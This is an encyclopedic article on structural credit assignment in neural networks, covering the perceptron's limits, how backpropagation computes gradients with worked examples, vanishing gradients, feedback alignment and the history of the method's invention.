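# Structural credit assignment and backpropagation in neural networks

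## The problem of crediting hidden units

Structural credit assignment is the problem of dividing credit or blame for an output among the internal parts of the system that produced it. In an artificial neural network, the parts are simple computing units joined by connections that each have an adjustable number. When the network labels a picture of a cat as a dog, some of those numbers need to change, and a learning rule has to determine which ones, in which direction and by how much. The standard solution is backpropagation, which calculates each connection's share of the error in one backward pass through the network. The problem dates from about twenty-five years before backpropagation became well known.

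The best-known early statement of the problem is in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961) by Marvin Minsky, an MIT mathematician and one of the founders of artificial intelligence. Minsky supposed that winning a game of chess involves a million internal decisions, and asked whether a learning machine could give each one a millionth of the credit. He answered that this works only in special cases, where the connections that receive the credit are nearly independent of one another. If each decision adds a small amount to the result regardless of the others, good decisions occur more often in wins than in losses, so equal shares favour them over many games. But if a decision helps alongside some decisions and hurts alongside others, equal shares reward it whenever it is part of a win, whether or not it helped. Minsky added that machines simple enough for equal shares to work are correspondingly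 weak at solving problems. He complained that many people working on "random neural nets" did not feel the urgency of this problem.

Minsky's example of failure was a program-writing machine that R. M. Friedberg had simulated on an IBM 704 computer. The machine had to write 64-instruction programs for a very simple imaginary computer. One task was to compute the AND of two bits (1 if both are 1, otherwise 0) and store the result in an assigned place. A generator produced a random program, the machine ran it, and each success raised the chance that the same instructions would appear in the same positions again. The Harvard Crimson reported in January 1958 that the computer learned from experience. The machine solved some extremely simple problems, but by Minsky's account it took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have.

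In *A Learning Machine*, Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959) changed the generator and the scoring, which improved the machine's performance to slightly worse than chance. They compared it with versions that had no scoring mechanism and concluded that grading single instructions can help learning. Minsky disagreed. He thought each improvement had merely made the search take larger and more random steps, which would bring any worse-than-chance search closer to chance. The comparison does suggest that the scoring had some effect, but Minsky was right to ask for at least one better-than-chance result before calling it learning. He thought the scheme failed because an instruction has no worth by itself. Credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions that do a job together, and Friedberg's scheme could not credit a group.

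Minsky's chess example combines two problems. Suppose a chess program loses after forty moves, and the mistake was move 23. Finding that move is temporal credit assignment, which means dividing credit or blame for a final outcome among the successive actions that led to it. Finding which internal parts of the program led it to choose move 23 is structural credit assignment. A network that labels pictures and gets feedback on each label faces only the structural problem.

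Anderson (1986), in *Learning and Problem Solving with Multilayer Connectionist Systems*, made this distinction and credited it to Waterman and Sutton. Waterman had made it in 1970, in work on a poker-betting program that assigned structural credit partly through a built-in table relating bets to the state of the game. Sutton (1984) addressed the temporal half of the problem in *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*. The terms "structural" and "temporal" credit assignment are still in use, and Tavakoli's 2021 thesis, *On structural and temporal credit assignment in reinforcement learning*, defines them much as Anderson did. In reinforcement learning, however, where a system learns from rewards for its actions, "credit assignment" alone now usually means the temporal kind, as it does in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret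 and colleagues, 2023).

### What one layer of weights can learn

A unit takes in several numbers, x₁ to xₙ, and puts out one. Each incoming connection has a weight, the adjustable number by which the signal passing along it is multiplied. The unit adds up the products. In the early networks it then compared the sum with a threshold, θ:

y = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > θ, and otherwise y = 0.

A layer is a set of units at the same stage of the network's computation. The last layer gives the network's answer. A hidden unit lies between input and output, and the training data do not give its correct activity.

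Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, called his networks of such units perceptrons and meant them as models of the brain. Rosenblatt (1962), in *Principles of Neurodynamics*, defined the error of an output unit as the required response minus the obtained response. With t for the required response (the target) and η for a small fixed step, the perceptron learning rule is

Δwᵢ = η(t − y)xᵢ and Δθ = −η(t − y).

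If the unit's output is correct, its weights and threshold stay the same. If it stayed off when it should have come on, the weights from its active inputs increase and its threshold decreases. If it came on when it should have stayed off, these changes are reversed.

A unit with two inputs can learn OR in four corrections, starting with both weights and the threshold θ at 0 and with η = 1. Input (1, 0) gives a sum of 0, which does not exceed the threshold, so the unit wrongly stays off; w₁ becomes 1 and θ becomes −1. Input (0, 0) then wrongly turns the unit on, so θ returns to 0. Input (0, 1) wrongly leaves it off, so w₂ becomes 1 and θ becomes −1. Showing (0, 0) again returns θ to 0. With w₁ = w₂ = 1 and θ = 0, the unit gives the right answer for all four inputs. By Rosenblatt's convergence theorem, if any setting of the weights gives the right answer to every example, the rule reaches one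 after a finite number of corrections.

Both formulas contain t, which the training data supply only for output units. Rosenblatt wrote that "the desired state of the A-unit is unknown" (A-units, or association units, were his hidden units). In most of his machines he avoided the difficulty by fixing the weights into the hidden units and training only the weights that led out of them. One of these, the Mark I, had 512 association units and learned all 26 letters of the alphabet in a fixed position, but on two typefaces at once it never got beyond about 85 per cent.

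### Why hidden units are necessary

With no hidden units at all, even a tiny problem can be out of reach. Exclusive-or, or XOR, is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. For a single threshold unit to compute it, four conditions must hold together:

| x₁ | x₂ | Required output | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | θ ≥ 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ > θ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ > θ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ |

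Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, but the last row requires the opposite. No such weights exist, so no training procedure can find them. On a graph, the four inputs are the corners of a square, and the two that need a 1 are diagonally opposite. The unit divides the plane with a straight line, and no straight line can separate those two corners from the other two. Problems that a line (or, with more inputs, a flat surface) can divide are called linearly separable, and XOR is not one of them.

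One hidden unit is enough to repair this. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, give a network in which the hidden unit h computes AND: it comes on when x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1.5. The output unit receives both inputs directly, and h as well through a weight of −2, and comes on when

x₁ + x₂ − 2h > 0.5.

For the four cases in the table, the left side equals 0, 1, 1 and 0, which is XOR. The output unit receives h as a third input, and given that input, the perceptron rule could learn the output weights.

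Suppose a machine has to learn h, and the output weights are already as above but h never comes on. Input (1, 1) then gives a sum of 2, so the output unit comes on when it should be off. Lowering the two direct weights enough to fix this error would spoil the answer to (1, 0) or (0, 1). Turning h on would fix it, but only because the weight from h to the output is −2. If that weight were +2, turning h on would make the error worse. The right correction for a hidden unit therefore depends on the weights between it and the output, which the perceptron rule doesn't use.

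### *Perceptrons* and the decline of the field

In 1969 Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of theorems about what networks with a single trainable layer can compute. Two of its main examples were parity, which asks whether the number of active inputs is odd (XOR is the case of two inputs), and connectedness, which asks whether a figure is in one piece. Rosenblatt had shown that a perceptron with enough fixed association units can learn any classification of a finite set of stimuli. The theorems are consistent with his result, since they concern how much of the input individual fixed units must cover. For parity, at least one unit must receive every input.

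Minsky and Papert proved much less about networks with trainable hidden units. They granted, as Rumelhart and colleagues point out, that a large enough hidden layer with the right connections can support any mapping from input to output. They also noted that nobody had a learning rule for hidden units as powerful as the one for a single layer, and they conjectured, but did not prove, that the extension to many layers would turn out "sterile".

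Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, interviewed people from the early projects and found that the field was in crisis by the mid-1960s, although many accounts say the book killed it. J. K. Hawkins had explained the XOR limit in a 1961 review, in the same journal volume as Minsky's article, and wrote that no one knew a general way to train the intermediate layers. At Stanford, Bernard Widrow's group could adapt the first layer of a two-layer network only if the second stayed fixed. With both layers free, Widrow recalled, they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded", and around 1965 they moved to adaptive filters and antennas, where their single-layer rule worked very well. The group at the Stanford Research Institute ran into the same obstacle while its funding was running out. It hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, to teach it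 the programming language LISP, and in 1966 it started work on a robot called Shakey.

The Hawkins review and a 1965 book by Nils Nilsson of the Stanford Research Institute are firmer evidence about motives than interviews given more than twenty years later. Nilsson's book states that no efficient procedure existed for training all the layers of a layered machine. Researchers were giving up on hidden units well before 1969, and for a technical reason. This does not rule out Minsky's influence, because his arguments had been circulating since the late 1950s and he had been a consultant to the Stanford Research Institute. Olazaran thinks those arguments did damage long before Perceptrons appeared, and calls the book a final "push".

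The stronger claim, that Minsky and Papert had shown neural networks to be a dead end, seems to have come afterwards. In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), Olazaran argues that this "official" reading grew out of the rise of symbolic AI, the rival approach that programs computers to manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and which by then had the institutions and the funding. Papert himself had doubts about the standard version. In *One AI or Many?*, an essay on the website Daily Papert, he called it a "romantic story" that had assigned him a role.

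### Rosenblatt's attempt to send errors back

Rosenblatt had tried to train hidden units himself, and a chapter of his 1962 book describes the attempt. He required that the error assigned to a hidden unit depend only on the unit's own signals, its outgoing weights and the errors of the units those weights lead to. He proved that a deterministic rule can fail under this restriction. His example has two inputs, two hidden units and two output units, and each input should turn on a different output unit. The task requires the hidden units to differ, but if all the weights start equal, the two units are always in the same state and receive the same correction, so they stay identical.

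So he brought in chance. His "back-propagating error correction procedure" first computes each output unit's error as before. Then, for every connection from a hidden unit to an output unit in error, it does one of the following:

- If the hidden unit is on, and the sign of its outgoing weight is opposite to the sign of the error, the unit receives −1 with probability p₁.
- If the hidden unit is off, and the two signs agree, it receives +1 with probability p₂.
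- If the hidden unit is off, and the signs disagree or the weight is zero, it receives +1 with probability p₃, which Rosenblatt kept small.

The procedure uses this total as the missing error and moves the weights from the hidden unit's active inputs one step in the direction of the total's sign. In the XOR network above, when h is wrongly off for the input (1, 1), the output error is −1 and the outgoing weight is −2. The signs agree, so with probability p₂ the procedure raises the weights into h, as it should.

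Rosenblatt proved that if a solution exists, the procedure finds one in finite time with probability 1, provided that every stimulus keeps recurring and the output weights stay bounded. This guarantee is weak because, by his own account, changing every weight at random for as long as errors continue would also succeed eventually if the weights are bounded. Simulations on telling horizontal from vertical bars gave mixed results. When the probabilities were large and the hidden thresholds low, the networks became unstable and learned more slowly than networks with fixed hidden units, because the hidden layer kept changing while the output layer was still adjusting to it. Rosenblatt reduced the problem by correcting the output weights first and sending an error back only if the mistake persisted. In one favourable case, small networks with 50 connections into each hidden unit and probabilities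 of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1 overtook networks with only four connections per hidden unit, which had done better when the hidden weights were fixed.

The procedure uses only the sign of an outgoing weight, not its size, and doesn't measure how much a change in a hidden unit would help. A more exact method would start with a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. A common choice is half the sum of the squared differences between targets and outputs. The gradient is the list of the loss's derivatives with respect to each weight, and each derivative is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. Gradient descent reduces the loss by moving every weight a small step against its derivative.

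With threshold units, the derivative of the loss gives no guidance for adjusting the hidden layer's weights. For example, if the hidden unit in the XOR network has two weights of 0.4 and a threshold of 1.5, the input (1, 1) gives a sum of 0.8 and the unit is off. Raising one weight to 0.5 increases the sum to 0.9, but the unit stays off, so the output and the loss don't change. The derivative is zero, although the change was in the right direction. The unit's output changes only when the sum crosses 1.5, and then it jumps. Rumelhart and colleagues describe the derivative of a threshold unit as infinite at the threshold and zero everywhere else. In 1961 Minsky had described the same landscape as the "mesa phenomenon", flat tableland broken by cliffs, on which small steps lead to aimless wandering. He saw it as an obstacle to search in general and cited it as part of the reason for Friedberg's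 failure. In a neural network the threshold causes the cliffs, so a unit whose output rises smoothly with its sum does not have them.

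## How backpropagation computes each weight's share of the error

Backpropagation computes the gradient by the chain rule. A weight affects a unit's summed input, the sum affects the unit's output, and the output affects the loss, so the derivative of the loss with respect to the weight is the product of the derivatives of these three steps. Every step therefore needs a usable derivative, which rules out threshold units. In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (*Nature*, 1986), Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams used sigmoid units, whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve.

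### The forward and backward passes

In the forward pass, the network receives an input and computes its layers in order. Unit j forms a weighted sum of its inputs, sⱼ, as a threshold unit does, but the sigmoid then turns the sum into the unit's output. With yᵢ for the signal from unit i and wⱼᵢ for the weight on that connection,

sⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢ yᵢ and yⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−sⱼ)).

A sum of 0 gives an output of 0.5, a large positive sum gives an output near 1, and a large negative sum gives an output near 0. The formula has no separate threshold because the weight on an extra input that always equals 1 has the same effect, and training can adjust it like any other weight.

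With tⱼ as the target for output unit j, the loss on one example is

L = ½ Σⱼ (yⱼ − tⱼ)².

The backward pass starts from the derivative of this loss with respect to each output, which is simply yⱼ − tⱼ. The slope of the sigmoid is yⱼ(1 − yⱼ), and multiplying by it gives the derivative with respect to the unit's sum:

δⱼ = ∂L/∂sⱼ = (yⱼ − tⱼ) · yⱼ(1 − yⱼ).

This number is the unit's blame. If it is positive, lowering the sum would reduce the loss, and if it is negative, raising the sum would. Each weight into the unit gets the unit's blame times the signal that the connection carried:

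∂L/∂wⱼᵢ = δⱼ yᵢ.

A connection that carried no signal gets no share, since a slightly different weight on it would have made no difference.

A hidden unit has no target, so its blame has to come from the units it feeds. Suppose the output of hidden unit i rises by a tiny amount. The sum of each unit j that it feeds then changes by that amount times wⱼᵢ, and the loss changes by the result times δⱼ. When the changes are tiny, these effects don't interfere with one another, so they add up:

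∂L/∂yᵢ = Σⱼ δⱼ wⱼᵢ.

The blame for a hidden unit's output is the sum, over the units it feeds, of each unit's blame times the connecting weight. A strong connection to a unit with a lot of blame therefore contributes a lot, and a negative weight reverses the contribution's sign. Contributions can also cancel when a higher output would reduce the error through one unit and increase it through another. Multiplying the total by the hidden unit's own slope, yᵢ(1 − yᵢ), gives δᵢ. Backpropagation uses δᵢ to compute the error derivatives for the unit's incoming weights and the unit's contribution to the blame of the layer below, then continues down to the first layer of weights.

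Gradient descent then changes every weight by

Δw = −η ∂L/∂w.

Rumelhart and colleagues added up the derivatives over all the training examples before changing the weights, though they noted that changing the weights after every example also works and saves memory. They sped up learning by adding a fraction of the previous change to each new one, so that successive changes in the same direction grow larger.

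### A worked example

Take a network with one input, x = 1, two sigmoid hidden units and one linear output unit. The linear unit's output equals its sum, so its slope is 1. The weights into the hidden units are w₁ = w₂ = 0, the weights out of them are v₁ = 2 and v₂ = −1, and the target is 1.

Both hidden units have a sum of 0, so both put out 0.5. The network's output is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the loss is ½(0.5 − 1)² = 0.125. The output unit's blame is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and the slope of each hidden unit is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The four derivatives follow, and with them the new weights after a step of size η = 0.4:

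| Weight | Derivative of the loss | Old value | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | −0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25 | 2 | 2.1 |
| v₂ | −0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25 | −1 | −0.9 |
| w₁ | −0.5 × 2 × 0.25 × 1 = −0.25 | 0 | 0.1 |
| w₂ | −0.5 × (−1) × 0.25 × 1 = +0.125 | 0 | −0.05 |

The two hidden units were equally active, but their shares of the error have opposite signs because the output unit adds the first unit's signal and subtracts the second's. The output was too low, so the first unit should be more active and the second less. A rule that gave both units equal shares of the error would have moved them in the same direction. With the new weights, the hidden units put out about 0.525 and 0.488, the network's output rises to about 0.664, and the loss falls to about 0.057.

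If v₁ and v₂ had been equal, the two hidden units would have received identical corrections at this step and every later one. Rosenblatt had broken this symmetry with a random learning rule, but Rumelhart and colleagues needed only small random starting weights.

### The cost in computation and memory

A more obvious way to find a derivative is to change one weight slightly, run the network again and see how the loss changes. This takes about one forward pass per weight, so a network with a million weights needs about a million passes for a single update. Backpropagation needs far fewer calculations because all the weights into a unit affect the loss through that unit. The backward pass computes the derivative of the loss with respect to the unit's input once and uses it for all of those weights. In a network with ten hidden layers of 100 units each, 100⁹ different routes lead from one unit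 in the first hidden layer to a single output, and the backward pass accounts for all of them without following each one separately.

The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) treats backpropagation as a case of "reverse mode" differentiation, which applies to any program built from differentiable steps. For a function with one output, computing the full gradient this way takes less than six times as much computation as evaluating the function, and typically two to three times as much. The survey also gives timings for a formula from chemistry. Estimating the gradient from small changes to the variables took about 7 times as long as evaluating the formula with 8 variables, and about 29 times as long with 50. Reverse mode took about twice as long in both cases.

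Marius Hobbhahn and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI counted the arithmetic operations in neural networks layer by layer and found that the backward pass usually takes about twice as many as the forward pass. In the forward pass, each layer multiplies its inputs by its weights. In the backward pass, each layer needs two multiplications of the same size, one to compute the derivatives for its weights and one to compute the derivatives passed to the layer below. The first layer needs only one because it has no layer below it. Together, the two passes take about three times as many operations as the forward pass alone, regardless of the number of weights.

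The larger practical burden is memory. The formula δⱼyᵢ contains the activity yᵢ from the forward pass, so the computer has to keep every activity until the backward pass reaches it. In large language models, this storage grows with the number of examples in a batch and the length of the text (Ahmed and Oyallon, *Know What You Need*, 2026). A common remedy is checkpointing, which stores only some of the activities and recomputes the rest when the backward pass needs them. This can add up to 33 per cent to the computation, consistent with adding one forward pass to the equivalent of three counted above. According to the *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), full recomputation had slowed training of the A.X K1 language model by several tens of per cent, so its developers recomputed only the parts that took up the most memory.

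Backpropagation may need only approximate activities. In a model with 488 million weights, Ahmed and Oyallon recomputed only the most important two-thirds of the components in the attention and feed-forward layers. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by 2.5 per cent.

### What backpropagation requires, and vanishing gradients

The backward pass requires knowing which units feed into which and what function each one computes. It can't propagate the error through a component whose workings are unknown, such as a physical device or outside software. The functions must also have usable derivatives, although a few isolated points where the derivative is undefined don't cause problems. The backward pass also needs the forward weights because it multiplies by them.

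Even when a network meets these conditions, the error signal can shrink as it passes down through the layers. The sigmoid's slope, y(1 − y), is at most 0.25, when the output is 0.5. Across ten sigmoid layers, the slopes alone can shrink the signal to about one millionth (0.25¹⁰) of its size, so the lowest layers hardly learn. This is called the vanishing gradient problem. The weights also multiply the signal, and large weights can make up for the shrinking. But they also tend to push the sums away from 0, towards the flat ends of the curve, where the unit is saturated and its slope is close to zero. If the slopes and weights together multiply the signal by more than 1 at each layer, it grows exponentially instead.

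In their 1986 book chapter, Rumelhart and colleagues regarded the small slope of saturated units as an advantage. Weights change most for units near the middle of their range, which are "not yet committed" to being on or off, and they believed this made learning more stable. In deeper networks, the small slope was a serious obstacle. Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, trained networks with one to five hidden layers of a thousand units each. In the sigmoid networks, the outputs of the top hidden layer quickly dropped to nearly 0, which blocked the error signal to all the layers below. With four hidden layers the network slowly recovered, but with five it never did. Glorot and Bengio suggest that the lower layers' random features are useless at first, so gradient descent suppresses their effect by pushing the top layer's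 outputs towards 0. The sigmoid is flat at that end of its range, whereas the hyperbolic tangent, a similar curve that runs from −1 to 1, is steepest at 0, and networks that used it did not get stuck in this way.

One remedy is to choose the size of the starting weights carefully. Glorot and Bengio calculated how the variance of the blame (the average squared size of its fluctuations) changes from layer to layer at the start of training, when the units behave almost linearly. In layers of n units, the usual random weights had a variance of 1/(3n), which cuts the variance of the blame to a third at every layer. Over ten layers, the blame's typical size shrinks about 240-fold. They proposed a variance of 2/(nᵢₙ + nₒᵤₜ), where nᵢₙ and nₒᵤₜ are the numbers of units in the two layers the weights connect. For layers of equal width this is 1/n, which keeps the variance of the blame constant. Networks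 that started this way learned substantially faster. However, the calculation covers only the start of training, and with the old weights the pattern of shrinking quickly reversed once training began.

A rectified unit outputs its sum if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise, so its slope is 1 when it is active and 0 when it is not. The slopes of active units therefore don't shrink the blame passed back through them, however many there are, but an inactive unit passes none back for that example. The slope is undefined at exactly 0, but this causes little trouble in practice. In *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, Glorot et al. reported that deep rectifier networks could reach their best performance on large labelled datasets without pre-training, an extra stage of learning from unlabelled data that deep networks had seemed to need.

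Residual connections let the gradient bypass layers on its way back through the network. A residual block adds its input h to its layers' output f(h), so the block outputs h + f(h). When h is a single number, the derivative is 1 + f′(h). The 1 comes from the addition, so it remains even when f′(h) is close to zero. If f′ is 0.1 in each of ten blocks, backpropagation multiplies the gradient by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. Without the additions, it would multiply the gradient by 0.1¹⁰, or one ten-billionth.

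### Whether the return weights must be exact

Backpropagation reuses the forward weights to carry the error backward. This is easy for a computer, but it is a problem for the theory that the brain learns by backpropagation. Nerve fibres carry signals quickly in only one direction, so a brain would need a second set of connections whose strengths exactly matched those of the first. Stephen Grossberg named this the weight transport problem.

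Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016), in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, replaced the return weights with fixed random numbers, a method they called feedback alignment. If the blame in the worked example returned through weights of 1 and 1 instead of 2 and −1, the derivative for w₁ would be −0.125 instead of −0.25. The derivative for w₂ would be −0.125 instead of +0.125, so w₂ would move the wrong way. A small step would still reduce the loss, because the change in w₁ would lower it more than the change in w₂ would raise it. In general, the random weights push the network in a useful direction if the blame they deliver is, on average, within 90 degrees of the blame that backpropagation would deliver. In this example, the angle is about 72 degrees.

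With random return weights, the angle typically starts at about 90 degrees, which is no help, but it shrinks during training. The random weights determine how the hidden units change, which affects their activity, and the output weights learn from that activity. As a result, the forward weights gradually come to resemble the return weights. The angle never reached zero, but learning did not require it to. On recognising handwritten digits, feedback alignment had an average error of 2.1 per cent, against 2.4 per cent for backpropagation.

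Feedback alignment has done much worse on larger tasks. Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, tested it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories. The network's top prediction was wrong for 93.08 per cent of the test images, against 71.43 per cent when the same kind of network was trained with backpropagation. Boeshertz, Pascanu and Clopath (2026), in *Overcoming Rank Collapse in Feedback Alignment*, found that accuracy fell as they added layers. They traced this to weight changes that kept pointing in the same few directions. When they forced the changes into even fewer directions, feedback alignment failed badly and backpropagation was hardly affected. An optimiser that spreads the changes over more directions raised the accuracy of a four-layer image network from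 59.5 to 69.5 per cent.

Accuracy can also hide a failure to train the middle of a network. In *What Accuracy and Gradient Cosine Miss*, Hao, Wan and Zhai (2026) compared feedback alignment with a control in which the residual blocks kept their random starting weights and only the layers around them learned. The control classified 34.9 per cent of small photographs correctly, compared with 34.5 per cent for feedback alignment and 60.7 per cent for backpropagation. The error signals from feedback alignment had looked reasonably well aligned with the true gradient on average, but the blocks they trained were no more useful than blocks with random weights.

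A variant called direct feedback alignment sends the output error straight to every hidden layer through a separate random matrix, so the layers needn't wait for one another. Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training*, tested it on ImageNet with two kinds of network:

| Method | ResNet-32 accuracy | ViT-Tiny accuracy |
|---|---|---|
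| Backpropagation | 69.22% | 73.58% |
| Fixed random feedback | 44.20% | 0.72% |
| Learned nonlinear feedback | 61.28% | 66.27% |

The learned feedback comes from small extra networks that imitate the layers above. These results still rely partly on backpropagation, because Lin and colleagues divided each network into three modules and used exact gradients inside each one.

Exact return weights are therefore unnecessary on small tasks, but on large ones the return path seems to need at least some information about the forward weights. Boeshertz and colleagues note that copying only the signs of the forward weights, as in Rosenblatt's procedure, brings performance closer to that of backpropagation, and that training the return weights along with the forward weights brings it closer still. *Deep Learning without Weight Transport* (2019) describes two ways to make the return weights follow the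 forward weights without copying them.

### What this kind of credit measures

A derivative measures the effect of a tiny change. In the worked example, the four derivatives predict that a step of size 0.4 will lower the loss by about 0.081. The loss actually falls by about 0.068 because the slopes change along the way.

Credit could also mean the effect of removing a unit by setting its output to 0. Removing the first hidden unit changes the network's output to −0.5 and raises the loss from 0.125 to 1.125. Removing the second instead changes the output to 1, the target, and lowers the loss to 0. Another candidate is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who produced it. A unit's Shapley value is the average change in loss when that unit is added, taken over every possible order of adding the units one at a time, starting with none. With neither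 hidden unit, the output is 0 and the loss is 0.5, so the two Shapley values must add up to 0.125 − 0.5 = −0.375.

| Measure of credit | First hidden unit | Second hidden unit |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative of the loss with respect to the unit's output | −1 | +0.5 |
| Loss with the unit minus loss without it | −1 | +0.125 |
| Shapley value | −0.75 | +0.375 |

By all three measures, the first unit helps and the second hurts. The first unit's effect is eight times as large as the second's when measured by removal, and twice as large by the other two measures.

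The disagreement becomes extreme when a unit is saturated. Suppose a network has a single hidden unit with an incoming weight of 10, an input of 1, an outgoing weight of 1 and a linear output, and the target is 0. The hidden unit outputs 0.99995, so the loss is almost 0.5. Removing the unit would reduce the loss to 0, and since it is the only unit, its Shapley value is also the whole loss. But its slope is only 0.000045, and so is the derivative for its incoming weight. A step of size 0.4 would lower that weight from 10 to 9.99998. An incoming weight of −10 would almost eliminate the error, but the effect of a small step doesn't reveal this. Backpropagation instead corrects the error through the outgoing weight, whose derivative is about 1.

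The derivative is the appropriate measure for gradient descent, which changes all the weights slightly at each step. It also requires by far the least computation. Testing the removal of each unit takes one forward pass per unit, and an exact Shapley calculation has to evaluate every combination of units, which takes more than a billion forward passes for only 30 units.

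## How backpropagation was discovered and became the standard method

Several people can claim to have invented backpropagation, partly because the word covers three achievements: the efficient backward calculation of derivatives, its use in training neural networks, and the demonstration that hidden units trained this way learn useful features. Engineers had the calculation by the early 1960s. Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, proposed using it on neural networks about ten years later, but hardly anyone noticed. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams provided the demonstration in 1986.

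### The backward calculation before neural networks

Control theory is the mathematics of steering a system, such as a rocket, towards a goal. An engineer can divide a flight into short stages, where the steering at each stage affects the rocket's position and speed at the next. The stages correspond to the layers of a network, and the steering commands correspond to its weights. A backward pass from the end of the flight therefore gives the derivative of the final result with respect to every command.

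The Chessprogramming wiki credits Henry J. Kelley with deriving the method in this setting in 1960. Arthur Bryson and Stuart Dreyfus published their own versions soon afterwards. The mathematics behind all three goes back to the Soviet mathematician Lev Pontryagin, according to Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*

Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, found a more general form in 1970 while studying rounding errors. A computer rounds the result of nearly every operation, and the errors carry through to the final answer. The effect of one rounding error is roughly its size times the derivative of the final answer with respect to the rounded value. A long calculation has thousands of intermediate values and one answer, so Linnainmaa needed the derivative of that answer with respect to each value. Training a network requires the same kind of calculation,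 with many weights and one loss. His procedure works backward through any sequence of differentiable operations, whether or not they form regular stages.

Linnainmaa told Griewank that the idea came to him on a sunny afternoon in a Copenhagen park. He didn't publish any of the results in English until 1976, and he did not present them as an efficient way to compute gradients, so they attracted little attention until Griewank telephoned him in the late 1980s. By then other people had found the same procedure while working on chemical plants, electronic circuits and compilers. Griewank reinvented it in 1987, after a colleague challenged him to find a function whose gradient could not be computed with about the same amount of work as the function itself. Even specialists in optimisation often didn't know that gradients could be computed this efficiently. In 1982 Phil Wolfe complained of a "common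 misconception" that computing a function of n variables and its gradient together takes about n + 1 times as much work as computing the function alone.

Linnainmaa has a good claim to having discovered the general form of the calculation, but the people who later trained neural networks with it do not seem to have learned it from him.

### What Werbos's thesis contained

Popular accounts often say that Werbos's 1974 thesis introduced the training of neural networks by backpropagation, as the host did when introducing him in *Dr. Paul Werbos* (2021), a Mind Matters News podcast interview. The thesis, *Beyond Regression: New Tools for Prediction and Analysis in the Behavioral Sciences*, solved a political forecasting problem.

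In 1972 Werbos proposed a broader thesis about a system that would learn how the world works, use that knowledge to make decisions, and serve as a model of the brain. Backpropagation was one part of it. By his account in the interview, the Harvard faculty told him to "take a little piece of it". The National Space Society's *Paul Werbos Biography* describes the thesis as a proposal for brain-like learning systems built from neural networks, which fits the 1972 plan better than the work he submitted.

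The faculty also doubted that the calculation was valid, a concern that Werbos, in *Backpropagation Through Time* (1990), called legitimate. He answered it with a theorem about what he called ordered derivatives. Suppose a program first computes z₂ = 4z₁ and then z₃ = 3z₁ + 5z₂. If z₁ rises by 1 and z₂ stays fixed, z₃ rises by 3, which is the ordinary partial derivative. But if the program also recomputes z₂, z₂ rises by 4 and adds another 20 to z₃. The total effect is 23, and this is the ordered derivative. With T for the final quantity and a plus sign to mark ordered derivatives, the theorem is

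∂⁺T/∂zᵢ = ∂T/∂zᵢ + Σⱼ (∂⁺T/∂zⱼ)(∂zⱼ/∂zᵢ),

where the sum runs over every zⱼ that the program computes after zᵢ. Each ordered derivative depends only on later ones, so a single pass from the end of the program to the beginning finds them all. If the program is a neural network and T is its loss, this pass is backpropagation. The theorem applies equally to an economic model, or to any other set of differentiable equations that a computer can work through in order.

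The forecasting problem came from Werbos's adviser, the political scientist Karl Deutsch, who had a theory of nationalism and social communication. Werbos recalled Deutsch saying that dozens of graduate students had failed to turn the theory into working mathematics. In such a forecasting model, each period's values depend on those of the period before, so adjusting the model's parameters requires tracing the error in a late forecast back through all the earlier periods. Werbos called his method "dynamic feedback" and used it with gradient descent to fit the model. He also built it into a statistics program at MIT, where it was used for economic models.

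Werbos discussed neural networks in his thesis but did not train any. Olazaran found that he had only commented on the possibility of doing so, and Werbos agreed that the thesis's mathematics "do not elaborate on neural nets". *Who invented backpropagation?*, a history that puts Linnainmaa first, calls the thesis's discussion of networks "preliminary". Werbos had gone further in papers he circulated at Harvard in 1971 and 1972. One of them, about 20 pages long, explained how to train a multilayer perceptron to recognise patterns. A scientist there told him it was clear and would work, but was too slight for a doctorate.

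Much of this early history rests on Werbos's memory, but Marvin Minsky gave it some support. Werbos had tried to interest Minsky in the idea around 1970, and Minsky mentioned Werbos unprompted when Olazaran asked about research funding. Minsky remembered that Werbos had thought of backpropagation, and said that he had not considered it practical.

Werbos published a proposal for neural networks in 1982, in the proceedings of a conference held in New York the year before. He described it as the first published paper to discuss the method at length as a way to adapt neural networks. He replaced the threshold unit with one whose output is 0 for negative sums, equals the sum between 0 and 1, and is 1 for larger sums. Between 0 and 1 its slope is 1, so an error can pass back through it.

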